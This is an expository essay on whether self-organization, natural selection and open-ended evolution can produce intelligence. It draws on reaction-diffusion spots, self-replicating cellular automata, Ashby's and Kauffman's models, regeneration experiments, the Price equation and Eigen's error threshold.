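# Self-organization and open-ended evolution as routes to intelligence

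## What self-organization, selection and open-ended evolution are

Self-organization occurs when local interactions among parts produce overall order without a central plan or controller. A flock of birds is the standard example: each bird reacts to its neighbours, and the flock turns as one without a leader. Other examples are crystals, convection in heated fluids and protein folding. Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system self-organizing when its components interact to produce a global pattern or behaviour. That definition alone would include a clock, which is excluded here because its parts are arranged according to a plan.

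Natural brains arose from processes that nobody planned, so researchers in several fields have asked whether unplanned processes could also produce intelligent machines. They disagree about which process could do so. The candidates include self-organization and evolution by natural selection, which requires conditions that many self-organizing systems don't meet. Some researchers are hopeful about open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms and, by most definitions, more complex ones. Much of the evidence comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes built in software, hardware or chemistry.

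### Order without heredity: the Gray-Scott model

The Gray-Scott model describes two chemicals that react and spread on a surface. Chemical U flows in steadily and serves as food. When two molecules of V meet one of U, they turn it into a third V (U + 2V → 3V), so V makes more of itself wherever both are present. V also decays into an inert product (V → P). Two equations describe how the concentrations change at each point:

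∂U/∂t = Dᵤ∇²U − UV² + F(1 − U)

∂V/∂t = Dᵥ∇²V + UV² − (F + k)V

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, which smooths out each chemical over the surface. The UV² term describes the reaction, which removes U and adds V at the same rate. F sets how fast fresh U arrives and how fast both chemicals wash out, and k is the rate at which V decays. The equations describe only these processes and contain no term for spots.

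In *Complex Patterns in a Simple System* (1993), Pearson solved these equations on a 256 by 256 grid. He began with U everywhere and no V, except in a small square in the middle, where he added V and a little random noise. By varying F and k, he found twelve kinds of pattern, including stripes, hexagons and half-formed spirals. The most striking were spots, small patches rich in V. A spot grows to a critical size, at which the difference in concentration between it and its surroundings can no longer sustain its centre. The centre then collapses, leaving two spots that grow and divide in turn until spots fill the surface. At some settings, crowded spots then disappear together and leave a hole, which the spots on its rim refill.

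The model also has attractors, which are states or cycles that a system settles into from many different starting points. The surface with no V is an attractor because small traces of V die out. *Information geometric analysis of phase transitions in complex patterns* (2015) describes how a larger disturbance moves the system to a different attractor. For some values of F and k, this is a motionless field of spots, while at other values the spots keep flickering chaotically.

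A spot is also a self-replicator, a structure that causes copies of itself to be made. In 1962 the mathematician E. F. Moore proposed a weak criterion for self-replication, which requires only that, for any number N, at least N copies eventually exist. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, point out that growing crystals meet a physical version of it. So do certain cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each update their state by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states. Under one such rule the grid copies any pattern, so the pattern's structure plays no part in causing the copying. Gray-Scott spots contribute more to their own copying than such patterns do, but much less than bacteria do.

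### What the spots would need in order to evolve

Heredity is the passing of differences from parent to copy, which preserves gains. Selection is the spread of some heritable variants over others because they leave more copies. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves. In designed systems, fitness also means the score used to choose which variants to copy.

Ordinary Gray-Scott spots have no heritable differences in their make-up. The reaction and diffusion rates fix the form of a stable spot, so a lopsided spot relaxes towards the same form as its neighbours, and its daughters take that form too. This pull towards an attractor makes spots robust, but it also erases new variations. Location is a partial exception, because a spot that divides in a rich patch leaves its daughters there, though they keep that advantage only while the patch lasts.

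Spots can therefore evolve only if they differ in some way that survives division and affects how many copies they leave. *Motility at the origin of life* (Froese, Virgo and Ikegami, 2013) describes a version of the model that meets both conditions. It adds a third chemical, which feeds on V much as V feeds on U. Some spots then have a small region of this chemical behind them, like a tail. The spot grows away from its tail and the tail follows, so the pair travels across the surface even where food is uniform. When a spot with a tail divides, its offspring often have tails too. A spot without a tail can also pick one up from a passing neighbour.

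Whether the tail helps depends on the surroundings. On an undisturbed surface, tailed spots colonize empty ground faster, but at the settings used they cannot invade ground that tailless spots already hold, and they eventually die out. Froese and colleagues then cleared a randomly chosen square in the right half of the surface every 1,000 time units by removing its food. Tailed spots persisted in that half because they reached the cleared squares first, but they lost out to tailless spots in the other half. Selection requires only a heritable difference that changes how many descendants survive, so it occurred here without anyone scoring the spots or choosing among them.

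It does not lead far, however, because a spot either has a tail or lacks one. Once each kind occupies the area where it does better, selection can produce little further change. Froese and colleagues call this limited rather than unlimited heredity, and they leave finding a more open-ended form to future work.

Heredity can arise without genes. In *Kinetic Origin of Heredity in a Replicating System with a Catalytic Network*, Kaneko modelled primitive cells as bags of molecules that catalyse one another's production and divide when they grow too full. Under some conditions the cells kept returning to the same chemical make-up, and molecules present in small numbers controlled what kind of cell resulted. Heredity in this model came from the chemistry itself, so nobody had to add it separately. It is a further property that only some self-organizing systems develop.

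Physical memory is easily mistaken for heredity. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) examine dust grains suspended in ionized gas, which arrange themselves into helices and other structures that fall apart as soon as the flow of energy stops. These structures carry traces of their past. For instance, they freeze at one pressure and melt at another. But Hinrichs and colleagues say they lack the heredity that open-ended evolution requires, because no separate record of instructions passes from one structure to the next. This standard is stricter than the one used for the spots, and tailed spots would also fail it.

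### Evolution that stops and evolution that does not

Langton's loops, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton published in 1984, do have such a record. Each loop is a pattern in a cellular automaton with a string of instructions circulating inside it. The loop follows the instructions to build a daughter loop and copies them into it. But the loops do not evolve. According to *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (2009), any change to a loop destroys its ability to reproduce, so no variant survives for selection to act on.

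Hiroki Sayama removed that obstacle in 1999 with a variant called evoloops. He revised the update rules so that dead loops dissolve and free their space, and so that many altered loops can still work. Collisions between loops change their instructions. Some of the altered loops still reproduce, and those that reproduce faster and survive better spread. The program does not define individuals or selection. Sayama and Nehaniv call evoloops the first self-reproducers of this kind to evolve by natural selection. Sayama is describing his own invention, and *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* is more guarded, granting heredity and selection in evoloops only "in a weak sense". On either account, the contrast with Langton's loops shows that a system can copy itself without evolving. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) also supports this distinction.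 Most of the spontaneously arising self-replicators it covers could tolerate mutations, but some could not evolve.

Selection is cumulative when it repeats over generations and each generation starts from what the last one kept. Cumulative selection can still stop producing new forms. Sayama and Nehaniv found that in nearly all the evolving systems they reviewed, one or a few species eventually took over. Open-ended evolution would avoid this end state. The usual example is life on Earth. Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, points to the great transitions in life's history, in which separate replicating units merged into larger ones, such as complex cells and later many-celled bodies. Researchers disagree about how to define open-endedness and how to tell when a system has it.

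### Two definitions of intelligence

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, treated the pursuit of a fixed goal by variable means as the mark of mind. Rainwater running off a hill reaches the valley unless a dam stops it, whereas a dog shut out of the kitchen tries the other door.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on a long list of psychologists' definitions and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat reasoning, planning and the rest as possible causes of intelligence and leave them out of the definition. They also give it a mathematical form, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) restates. In simplified notation:

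Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all environments a computer could simulate, with rewards kept finite, and simpler environments count for more. The scale runs from the simplest reactive agents to a theoretical ideal, but nobody can use it directly to test a real system. The weighting is contested. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

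Whether self-organizing systems count as intelligent depends partly on whether we use James's criterion or Legg and Hutter's, even before we consider any evidence. James's criterion makes it easier to include them. A Gray-Scott spot maintains itself while drifting towards food and moving away when an experimenter drains the chemicals beside it. If its persistence counts as a goal, the spot can be called slightly intelligent. On that reading, any attractor that a system can reach by many paths could count as a goal, and nearly every system would have some intelligence.

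By Legg and Hutter's standard, the spot would rank very low because it can do so little in so few surroundings. The question is then how a system comes to do many things in many surroundings, which favors those who emphasize selection or learning. Legg and Hutter also consider speed. They note that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence. Evolution works somewhat like this, so it could produce intelligent animals without being intelligent itself.

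Their definition has its own bias. It presupposes an agent already distinct from its surroundings, and their formal version needs some way to tell the agent what its goal is. That fits designed training, in which builders adjust a model towards an objective they chose, better than it fits evolution, where nobody sets the goal. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) starts from the problems with this definition and examines how intelligent agents become distinct agents in the first place. Breadth is still the fairer test for a debate about intelligent machines, because few people doubt that simple systems can home in on a target or would be satisfied with a machine that did only that.

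### What "key to intelligence" can mean

People who call self-organization or evolution the key to intelligence may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that the process contributes to intelligence, making it arise more easily or in a richer form. A stronger claim is that the process is necessary, which a single intelligent system that arose without it would refute. A third is that the process is sufficient, meaning that it yields intelligence with nothing else added. The fourth is that it is the best way to build intelligent machines, which depends on cost, time and the available alternatives, most obviously designed training.

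Evolution on Earth produced human brains, so it was enough to produce intelligence at least once, given a planet and billions of years. This doesn't show that every intelligent system must evolve, or that an engineer should wait for one to evolve. Cisneros says only that some evolutionary mechanism may be necessary for advanced artificial intelligence.

Loose definitions of self-organization cause similar problems. Gershenson suggests that most artificial neural networks are implicitly self-organizing, since training changes the strength of the connections among their units. If so, much of modern AI already relies on self-organization, and calling it necessary for intelligence is not very informative. But when people design the training, their objective steers these changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-organization has no central plan.

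The thesis to be tested is that self-organization contributes to complexity and to open-ended evolution, but is not enough to produce either intelligence or friendly behaviour. Friendly behaviour reliably respects human interests, even when the system could gain by not doing so. The thesis leaves open whether self-organization is necessary, and whether it is a good way to build anything. The claim about intelligence, read literally, is already settled, since the spots organize themselves and are not intelligent in any sense that matters for machines. The serious dispute is over systems with more parts, energy and time.

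There are three main views of how self-organization and open-ended evolution relate to intelligence. The first, which draws on the work of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and the biologist Stuart Kauffman, is that self-organization is the root of intelligence. The second is that self-organization supplies only order, which heredity and selection must turn into function. The third is that open-ended evolution is a stepping stone to intelligent machines, meaning an intermediate system that makes them achievable whether or not it resembles them. Only the first view conflicts directly with the thesis, and only if "root" means that nothing else is needed.

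## The view that self-organization is the root of intelligence

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave the first general argument for this view. He was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The nervous system seemed to him to both obey fixed physical laws and reorganize itself, but he noted in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that many people thought no machine could do both. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he went much further and argued that every isolated system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their "environments".

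The core argument, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, is that most states of a system are unstable, so the system leaves them and moves towards the few where it can stay. In doing so it rejects some states and retains others, which Ashby called selection. He concluded that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium.

Ashby illustrated this with a computer whose memory holds random digits. The machine repeatedly takes two digits, multiplies them and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. An odd digit times an even one gives an even product, so even digits gradually displace odd ones. Zero times anything is zero, so zeros eventually displace everything else. Ashby described the zeros as the digits best suited to survive in that world, although nobody had programmed the machine to favor them.

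In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby extended the argument from stability to learning. The statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes the steps in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Whatever lasts in a system must resist the forces that change it, and forms that copy themselves resist especially well. Where stability can develop locally, the lasting forms have parts that work together against disturbance. If the disturbances differ from one generation to the next but stay the same within each, the most resistant forms will be organisms that learn, because they can adjust to whatever surroundings they meet.

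Ashby's "selection" differs from natural selection, because a system can settle into a stable state without containing any variants that leave copies. Settling may achieve little. In the example of the digits, it leaves a memory full of zeros that does nothing. Copying and generations enter only in the later steps, and Ashby doesn't explain in his summary how an arbitrary system would acquire them. Shalizi adds that some chaotic systems never settle, though he thinks Ashby "really was on to something" and would restate the argument in terms of attractors. Ashby also hedged the claim about intelligence. He expected each deterministic system to evolve its own sort of life and intelligence, but "possibly in the zero degree", so even the memory full of zeros is consistent with his claim.

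In the 1962 paper, Ashby also denied that anything can organize itself in the strict sense. He defined a system's organization as the rule that takes its present state to the next one. If that rule seems to change with the state of the system, the system is really following a larger, fixed rule that covers the changes. If something outside changes the rule, the system hasn't organized itself, and counting the outside influence as part of the system gives a larger system whose rule is again fixed. Ashby accepted a weaker sense, in which separate parts become joined. But according to quotations in Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* (2017), he held that no machine could change by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. It could appear to do so only when coupled to a second machine.

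Flocks and Gray-Scott spots organize themselves in the weaker sense, so this denial doesn't apply to them. It matters for intelligence, which requires behaviour to improve. Ashby's adaptive machine, the homeostat, had to keep a few essential variables within safe limits. When a change in its surroundings pushed them out, a higher level of the machine reset the lower level's connections at random, and the machine survived if the new connections happened to work. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's paper, compares these resets to random mutations in evolution. He stresses that Ashby attributed the machine's new behaviour to the resets, not to an innate ability to change itself.

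### Kauffman's "order for free"

Stuart Kauffman, a biologist partly inspired by *Design for a Brain*, wanted to know how much of the order in living things would exist without selection. In 1969 he proposed a model of the genes in a cell, now known as a random Boolean network. Each of its N genes is either on or off and receives inputs from K genes chosen at random. A random rule determines the gene's next state for every combination of inputs, and all the genes update together. Since the network has only 2^N states and follows fixed rules, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle of states, called an attractor.

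The length of the cycles depends heavily on K. If every gene receives input from every other, a typical cycle is on the order of 2^(N/2) steps long. With 200 genes that is about 10^30 steps, which would take longer than the age of the universe even at a million steps a second. With K = 2, Kauffman found typical cycles of only about √N states. A network of 100,000 genes has 2^100,000 possible states but would settle into a cycle of roughly 317 of them.

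A short calculation explains why K = 2 is special. Suppose one gene flips. On average it feeds K others, and if the rules are unbiased, each of those has a one in two chance of changing as a result. One change therefore leads to K/2 changes at the next step, and (K/2)^t after t steps. Below K = 2 disturbances die out, and above it they spread through the network. If the rules instead turn genes on with probability p, the boundary lies at

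K = 1 / (2p(1 − p))

which equals 2 when p is one half. The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau derived this condition in 1986.

Kauffman identified the attractors with cell types. Liver and skin cells carry the same genes, and on his account they differ because the network has settled into different cycles. He called the result "order for free" because it is typical of sparsely connected networks, so evolution would not have to search for it. He also estimated that the number of attractors grows as √N, which for 100,000 genes came close to the 250 or so known human cell types. That match has not held up, because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved in 2003 that the number of attractors at K = 2 grows faster than any power of N. These corrections do not affect the boundary between stability and spreading disturbance, but a stable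 network need not do anything useful.

Kauffman's second model concerns the limits of selection. In an NK landscape, a genotype s has N genes, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on the states of K other genes:

F(s) = (1/N) Σ fᵢ(sᵢ and the K genes that affect it)

The model draws every contribution fᵢ at random. When K = 0, each gene can improve independently, so the landscape has one peak and small steps uphill always lead there. When K = N − 1, changing one gene changes every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. A genotype is a local peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. In this case the probability of that is 1/(N + 1), so the landscape has about 2^N/(N + 1) peaks, or about 50,000 for 20 genes. A population that climbs by single mutations soon gets stuck on one of them.

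The peaks that such a climb can reach also get lower if K rises along with N. Their heights fall towards the average of the whole landscape, because genes that help in one combination do harm in others. Kauffman called this a complexity catastrophe. He also argued that mutation limits selection, because a larger genome suffers more mutations per copy, and these can push a population off a peak faster than selection brings it back. In *The Origins of Order* (1993) he concluded that when selection is this weak, the order we see in organisms is probably typical of such systems and persists despite selection.

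This conclusion assumes that interactions are dense and random. If genes work in groups that affect one another only slightly, K stays small and selection remains effective. Even where selection fails, the model gives no reason to think that self-organization would produce the function that selection could not. Kauffman himself kept a role for selection. He thought that self-organized systems near the boundary have smoother landscapes, on which small mutations mostly have small effects, so selection can improve them. On this view, self-organization is a precondition for effective evolution, which is a weaker claim than that it produces intelligence on its own.

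### The edge of chaos

Several researchers took the boundary at K = 2 as a sign that complex behaviour occurs between order and chaos. Christopher Langton, who invented the self-copying loops, applied this idea to cellular automata. Computation requires storing information and sending it across the grid. Patterns that freeze at once cannot send signals, and chaotic patterns destroy stored information. Langton therefore expected rules capable of complex computation to lie near the transition between order and chaos.

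To locate the transition, he used a number called λ, which for a two-state cellular automaton is the fraction of entries in the rule table that output 1. As λ rises from zero, rules tend to produce first fixed patterns, then repeating cycles, then long-lived complex patterns, and finally apparent randomness. This holds only on average, and two rules with the same λ can behave very differently.

Norman Packard tested the idea in 1988 with a genetic algorithm, a program that copies the better-scoring candidates with random changes. He evolved rules for a row of cells, which should all end as 1 if more than half of them started as 1, and all end as 0 otherwise. The task is hard because each cell's next state depends only on itself and three neighbours on either side, so information has to cross the whole row. Packard reported that evolution favoured rules near the two critical values of λ, about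 0.23 and 0.83. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"* (1993) recounts that the experiment served as evidence that rules capable of complex computation tend to occur at the transition.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment and got very different results. They also argued that Packard's interpretation conflicted with the mathematics of the task. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should favour neither, and its λ should be near one half. For example, one known rule has a λ of exactly one half, where most rules are chaotic, yet it settles into the right answer. On a row of 149 cells, it turned a start with 48% 1s into all 0s and a start with 52% 1s into all 1s.

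The failed replication removed the main experimental support for the claim that evolution drives computing systems to the edge of chaos. It did not refute Langton's point about memory and communication, or the mathematics of Boolean networks. But the experiments fit the rival view, which emphasizes selection, fairly well. Cells interacted locally under every rule the program tried, yet most random rules cannot do the task. Better rules emerged because the program scored the rules and copied the best ones.

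### Proteins and membranes

In *The Uniqueness of Biological Self-Organization* (2007), Jonathan Edelmann and Michael Denton, a long-standing critic of Darwinism, examine the materials of life rather than models. They argue that natural selection can be the main creative force in evolution only if it built most adaptive complexity in small steps, keeping each improvement over many generations. Some biological structures form differently. A protein begins as a chain of amino acids, and attractions among its parts fold it into an intricate shape in anywhere from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. Cell membranes form because their molecules have one end that attracts water and another that repels it, so in water they line up in a double sheet.

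Edelmann and Denton accept that selection can fine-tune such structures. But they argue that if self-organization also accounts for adaptive order at higher levels, up to the whole organism, then selection is not the main creative force in evolution. They add that self-organizing systems are easy to make in cellular automata but hard to make from real materials. They take the rarity of real self-organizing systems as a hint that the basic forms of life follow from the laws of nature, as many biologists believed before Darwin.

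Membranes support Edelmann and Denton's case better than proteins do. Suitable molecules will form a sheet whatever their history, so early life may have obtained its first compartments without selection. A protein's shape, however, depends on the order of its amino acids, which the organism inherits. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random sequences for proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that only about one in 100 billion could do so. Physical forces fold the chain, but some process has to find and preserve the rare chains that are useful. Edelmann and Denton would need to show that order at higher levels arises the way membranes do.

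### Cells that solve unfamiliar problems

A more recent argument concerns what living tissue does when experimenters disrupt it. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argue that flexible problem-solving began long before brains. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI. Pezzulo and Levin adopt James's criterion and add scalability, the ability to take on new kinds of problems and set new goals.

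Three animals supply their main examples:

- Experimenters can produce tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* with eyes on their tails. The optic nerves from these eyes reach the spinal cord and not the brain, yet the animals can use what the eyes detect in tests of visual learning.
- Barium blocks the channels through which potassium passes in and out of cells, and it quickly destroys the heads of planarian flatworms. The worms then regrow heads that work in barium. The new heads differ in the activity of only a handful of genes, out of tens of thousands that the cells might have adjusted.
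- In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally shows eight to ten cells around a central channel. When experimenters give the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grow larger and fewer of them build the same tube. If the cells are enormous, a single one bends around itself to leave the channel open.

The newts fit James's criterion especially closely because they form the same tubule shape by different means. Ordinary tubules depend on cells communicating with one another, whereas the giant cell relies on its internal skeleton to bend.

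Pezzulo and Levin compare such systems by their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A goal here is a preferred state that the system steers towards, with or without awareness. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilize food prices over the coming century. A single cell's goals span microns and minutes. Cells that share electrical signals can jointly maintain the pattern of a whole organ, which is how an axolotl restores a lost limb. A honey bee's goals may cover a wide area but a short time. The cone also has dimensions other than space and time.

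The light cone partly answers the worry that James's criterion makes any attractor a goal. A Gray-Scott spot may still have a goal, but a very small one. However, the light cone only describes differences, and there is no agreed way to measure it yet. There is also no agreed way to measure the boundary between a system and its surroundings, which Pezzulo and Levin describe with a statistical tool called a Markov blanket. They acknowledge that critics doubt whether this tool extends from cells to whole organisms and societies.

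They attribute life's flexibility to five design principles. The first is autonomy. Organisms have to keep themselves alive from the start, whereas builders usually give an AI system its data and objectives. Organisms also grow by assembling active components, cells that already sense and respond on their own. Most robots instead combine a central program with passive hardware.

The third principle is continuous rebuilding. Cells die and new ones replace them, and each embryo must interpret compressed genetic instructions afresh. Pezzulo and Levin contrast this with machine-learning systems that lose old skills as they learn new ones. The fourth principle is that organisms exploit physical constraints, much as some walking robots use gravity and the shape of their legs for work that would otherwise need a controller.

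The last principle is pervasive signalling, which lets a goal of the whole body guide its parts. If an experimenter grafts a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers even though they have no local damage. Pezzulo and Levin call this top-down control. It can still count as self-organization, because the target pattern is spread across the tissue and no single cell directs the change. But a stored target guides growth partly as a plan would, so we need to know how the tissue acquired it.

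Evolution is the natural explanation for cells' ability to adapt to new conditions. Pezzulo and Levin stress that the tadpoles needed no new rounds of mutation and selection to see with misplaced eyes. That rules out selection for this particular arrangement, but not for a general ability to cope with unusual ones. Embryos have always faced injuries and faulty parts, and those that could compensate would have left more descendants. Planaria may never have encountered barium before, but they could have inherited a general way of responding to disturbed cells. The experiments can't separate self-organization from the effects of past selection, because they all use cells whose ancestors survived that selection.

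Pezzulo and Levin largely accept the usual account of evolution's role. In their account, evolution produced the recipe for intelligence, and it passes on general learning strategies rather than fixed solutions. For example, humans can learn that driving too fast is dangerous even though there were no cars when they evolved. They write that most species get better at solving problems mainly over evolutionary time, often through arms races with other species. Unlike the usual account, they think selection works on cells that can already solve problems. If so, a mutation doesn't have to specify every detail of a new body for it to function.

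Their evidence therefore supports self-organization as a contributor to intelligence. Showing that it is sufficient would require similar flexibility in matter with no history of selection. Research on natural induction is more directly relevant to that question, because it studies how a physical system can improve its responses as its connections slowly give way under stress. Generative AI poses a problem for the claim that self-organization is necessary. Pezzulo and Levin grant that it may be quite flexible within tasks that people set, although it embodies few of their principles. They hope the advantages of those principles will appear in scalability and autonomy, and propose testing machines as biologists test animals, by disturbing them and seeing which abilities remain.

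### Intelligence as a process

Pezzulo and Levin describe intelligence as something that systems have, whereas *Open Ended Intelligence*, by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, identifies it with the process that forms those systems. They argue that becoming intelligent means bringing forth a world of distinct objects and relations where none existed before. They call this process individuation, a form of self-organization in which the agent, its surroundings and its goals take shape together.

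Weinbaum and Veitas argue that defining intelligence by goals leaves out the work of finding a problem, because an agent that already has a goal already has a problem to solve. Adding more goals doesn't help, and a "universal goal" that included every possible aim would be absurd, because any step towards some aims would be a step away from others. An agent needs a particular perspective before it can act intelligently, and they think that acquiring one takes intelligence too. They also point to agents that meet without knowing each other's goals and develop new ones as they interact, with neither side fixed in advance.

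Weinbaum and Veitas's view comes closest to making self-organization literally the root of intelligence, but partly by definition. If intelligence is a kind of self-organization, no experiment could show that self-organization fails to produce it. It would still be an open question which self-organizing processes lead to agents that can do many things. That is hard to answer in Weinbaum and Veitas's terms, because they concede that their concept of intelligence can never be "spoken of clearly". They also observe that intelligent agents don't appear ready-made and that "some evolutionary process is necessarily involved".

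### Growing neural networks

In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist in Berlin, argues that the genome encodes rules for growth rather than a wiring diagram. The wiring appears only as cells follow those rules over time, with each stage creating the conditions for the next. Engineers usually skip this growth process. They choose the layout of an artificial neural network, give its connections random strengths and start training it. Hiesinger suspects that growth adds information that learning alone can't easily replace.

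Hiesinger compares growth to Rule 110, a cellular automaton with two states and an eight-entry rule table. Its patterns become so intricate that the only known general way to find out what it will do is to run it. If brains develop in a similar way, nobody can read the finished wiring off the genome, and growing a brain-like network may be the only way to get one. But an engineer can't work backwards from the desired network to the rules that would grow it. Hiesinger's answer is evolution, which changes the genome, lets the organism grow and keeps the changes that turn out well.

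Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, builds self-organizing systems. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* (2021), he argues that conventional neural networks are brittle when conditions change, and that networks made of many parts following local rules could repair and adapt themselves. His examples include neural cellular automata, grids in which every cell runs the same small trained network.

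In an experiment published in 2020, Risi and Elias Najarro gave a simulated four-legged robot a neural network with random connection strengths. Each connection had its own local rule for growing stronger or weaker according to the activity of the two units it joined. The robot learned to walk in fewer than 100 time steps, without any reward or error signal, and it could adapt to damage it had not met in training. The connections organized themselves during the robot's lifetime, but they followed rules that Najarro and Risi had found beforehand through an evolutionary search, which scored many versions by how well the robot moved.

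## The view that heredity and selection do what self-organization cannot

People who hold the second main view think that most of the useful order in living things arose as it did in Najarro and Risi's robot, where selection kept whatever worked. Their main reason is that evolution has known regularities, which are dependable patterns that let an observer predict or steer it. Some of these regularities follow from arithmetic, and experiments on bacteria and simulated organisms have revealed others.

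### Why keeping gains matters

Suppose a useful structure needs five parts, and a random try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing any given part. If all five have to appear in the same try, the search takes about 1,000^5, or 10^15, tries on average. If the search can find one part, keep it and then look for the next, each part takes about 1,000 tries and the whole structure about 5,000. At one try per second, the first search would last about 32 million years and the second less than an hour and a half.

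Finding parts one at a time works only if each part is kept. Suppose every try also carries some risk of losing everything found so far. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, the average number of tries needed rises from 5,000 to 31,000. With a risk of 9 in 1,000, it rises to about 11 million. Heredity keeps such losses rare, and selection spreads each gain, so many individuals can then acquire the next part. But selection can spread a part only if it helps when it first appears, so selection would do little for five parts that are useless until all of them are present. A part can also spread for one reason and later serve another, as feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

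In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins described a well-known program that had to produce a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Random typing would produce the line about once in 10^40 tries. The program instead copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line and repeated the process. It succeeded in 43 generations. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one respect, because natural selection has no distant target. In nature, each intermediate form has to do well against its rivals at the time.

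Gains can also accumulate without copying. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby imagined a thousand wheels, each of which stops at the letter A half the time. Spinning all of them together until every wheel shows an A would take about 2^1000 attempts, but leaving each A in place and spinning only the others again would take about eleven. Proteins fold faster for a similar reason, because contacts that form early tend to hold while the rest of the chain moves. But a folding chain keeps whatever is stable, while selection keeps whatever leaves more copies. An eye is no more stable than a patch of plain skin, so a process that kept only stable things would not favor eyes.

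### How a population responds to selection

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found a general way to express how a population changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

In this equation, z is the value of some trait in a parent, such as height, and z̄ is its average over the population. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The last term measures all the change that occurs in transmission, by averaging these differences with more weight given to parents with more offspring.

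For example, suppose three individuals have trait values of 1, 2 and 3, and leave 1, 1 and 2 exact copies. The average number of copies is 4/3, which gives these values:

| Trait value (z) | Copies | Relative fitness (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two separate averages, or 2.25 − (1 × 2) = 0.25. Since the copies are exact, Δz is zero and the last term disappears. The change in the average then equals the covariance, a result that *The Price Equation Program* (2018) states in general form. The average rises from 2 to 2.25, which matches the direct average of the four offspring, 1, 2, 3 and 3.

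The last term explains why lopsided Gray-Scott spots don't evolve. Suppose the same three individuals leave the same numbers of offspring, but every offspring relaxes to a value of 2, whatever its parent's value. The covariance is still 0.25. The last term is now (0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 − 1.5 × 1) / 3, or −0.25, so the average stays at 2. The parents differ in fitness, but the pull towards the attractor cancels the effect of selection in every generation.

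The equation also distinguishes Ashby's selection from biological selection. In his random-digit example, we can treat each new digit as the offspring of the digit it replaced. Every digit then leaves exactly one offspring, so fitness doesn't vary, the covariance is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole shift towards zeros.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions of its terms and makes no predictions by itself. Critics have compared it to advising a football team to win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is valuable mainly as a general definition of selection.

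The Price equation yields predictions once we add facts about the organisms. If individuals with a trait value of 3 keep leaving twice as many exact copies as the others, the average will rise from 2.25 to 2.5, then to 2.7, and will approach 3 but never pass it, because the population runs out of variation. Price showed that the covariance between fitness and the trait equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore has no effect on a trait that doesn't vary or doesn't affect fitness. The equation doesn't explain where new variants come from.

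### How much information copying can preserve

Many new variants come from copying errors, but too many errors destroy what selection has gained. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. He considered one best sequence, which copies itself σ times as fast as any of its mutants. If q is the chance of copying a single site correctly, a sequence of L sites comes through without any error with probability q^L. The best sequence can hold its own only if its advantage makes up for its faulty copies:

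σ · q^L > 1

This gives a maximum length of

L = ln σ / −ln q

With an error rate of 0.01 per site and a tenfold advantage, the limit is about 230 sites. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. In a longer sequence, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the best version is lost among its mutants. Raising the advantage to a hundredfold only doubles the limit, while cutting the error rate to 0.001 raises it tenfold, to about 2,300 sites.

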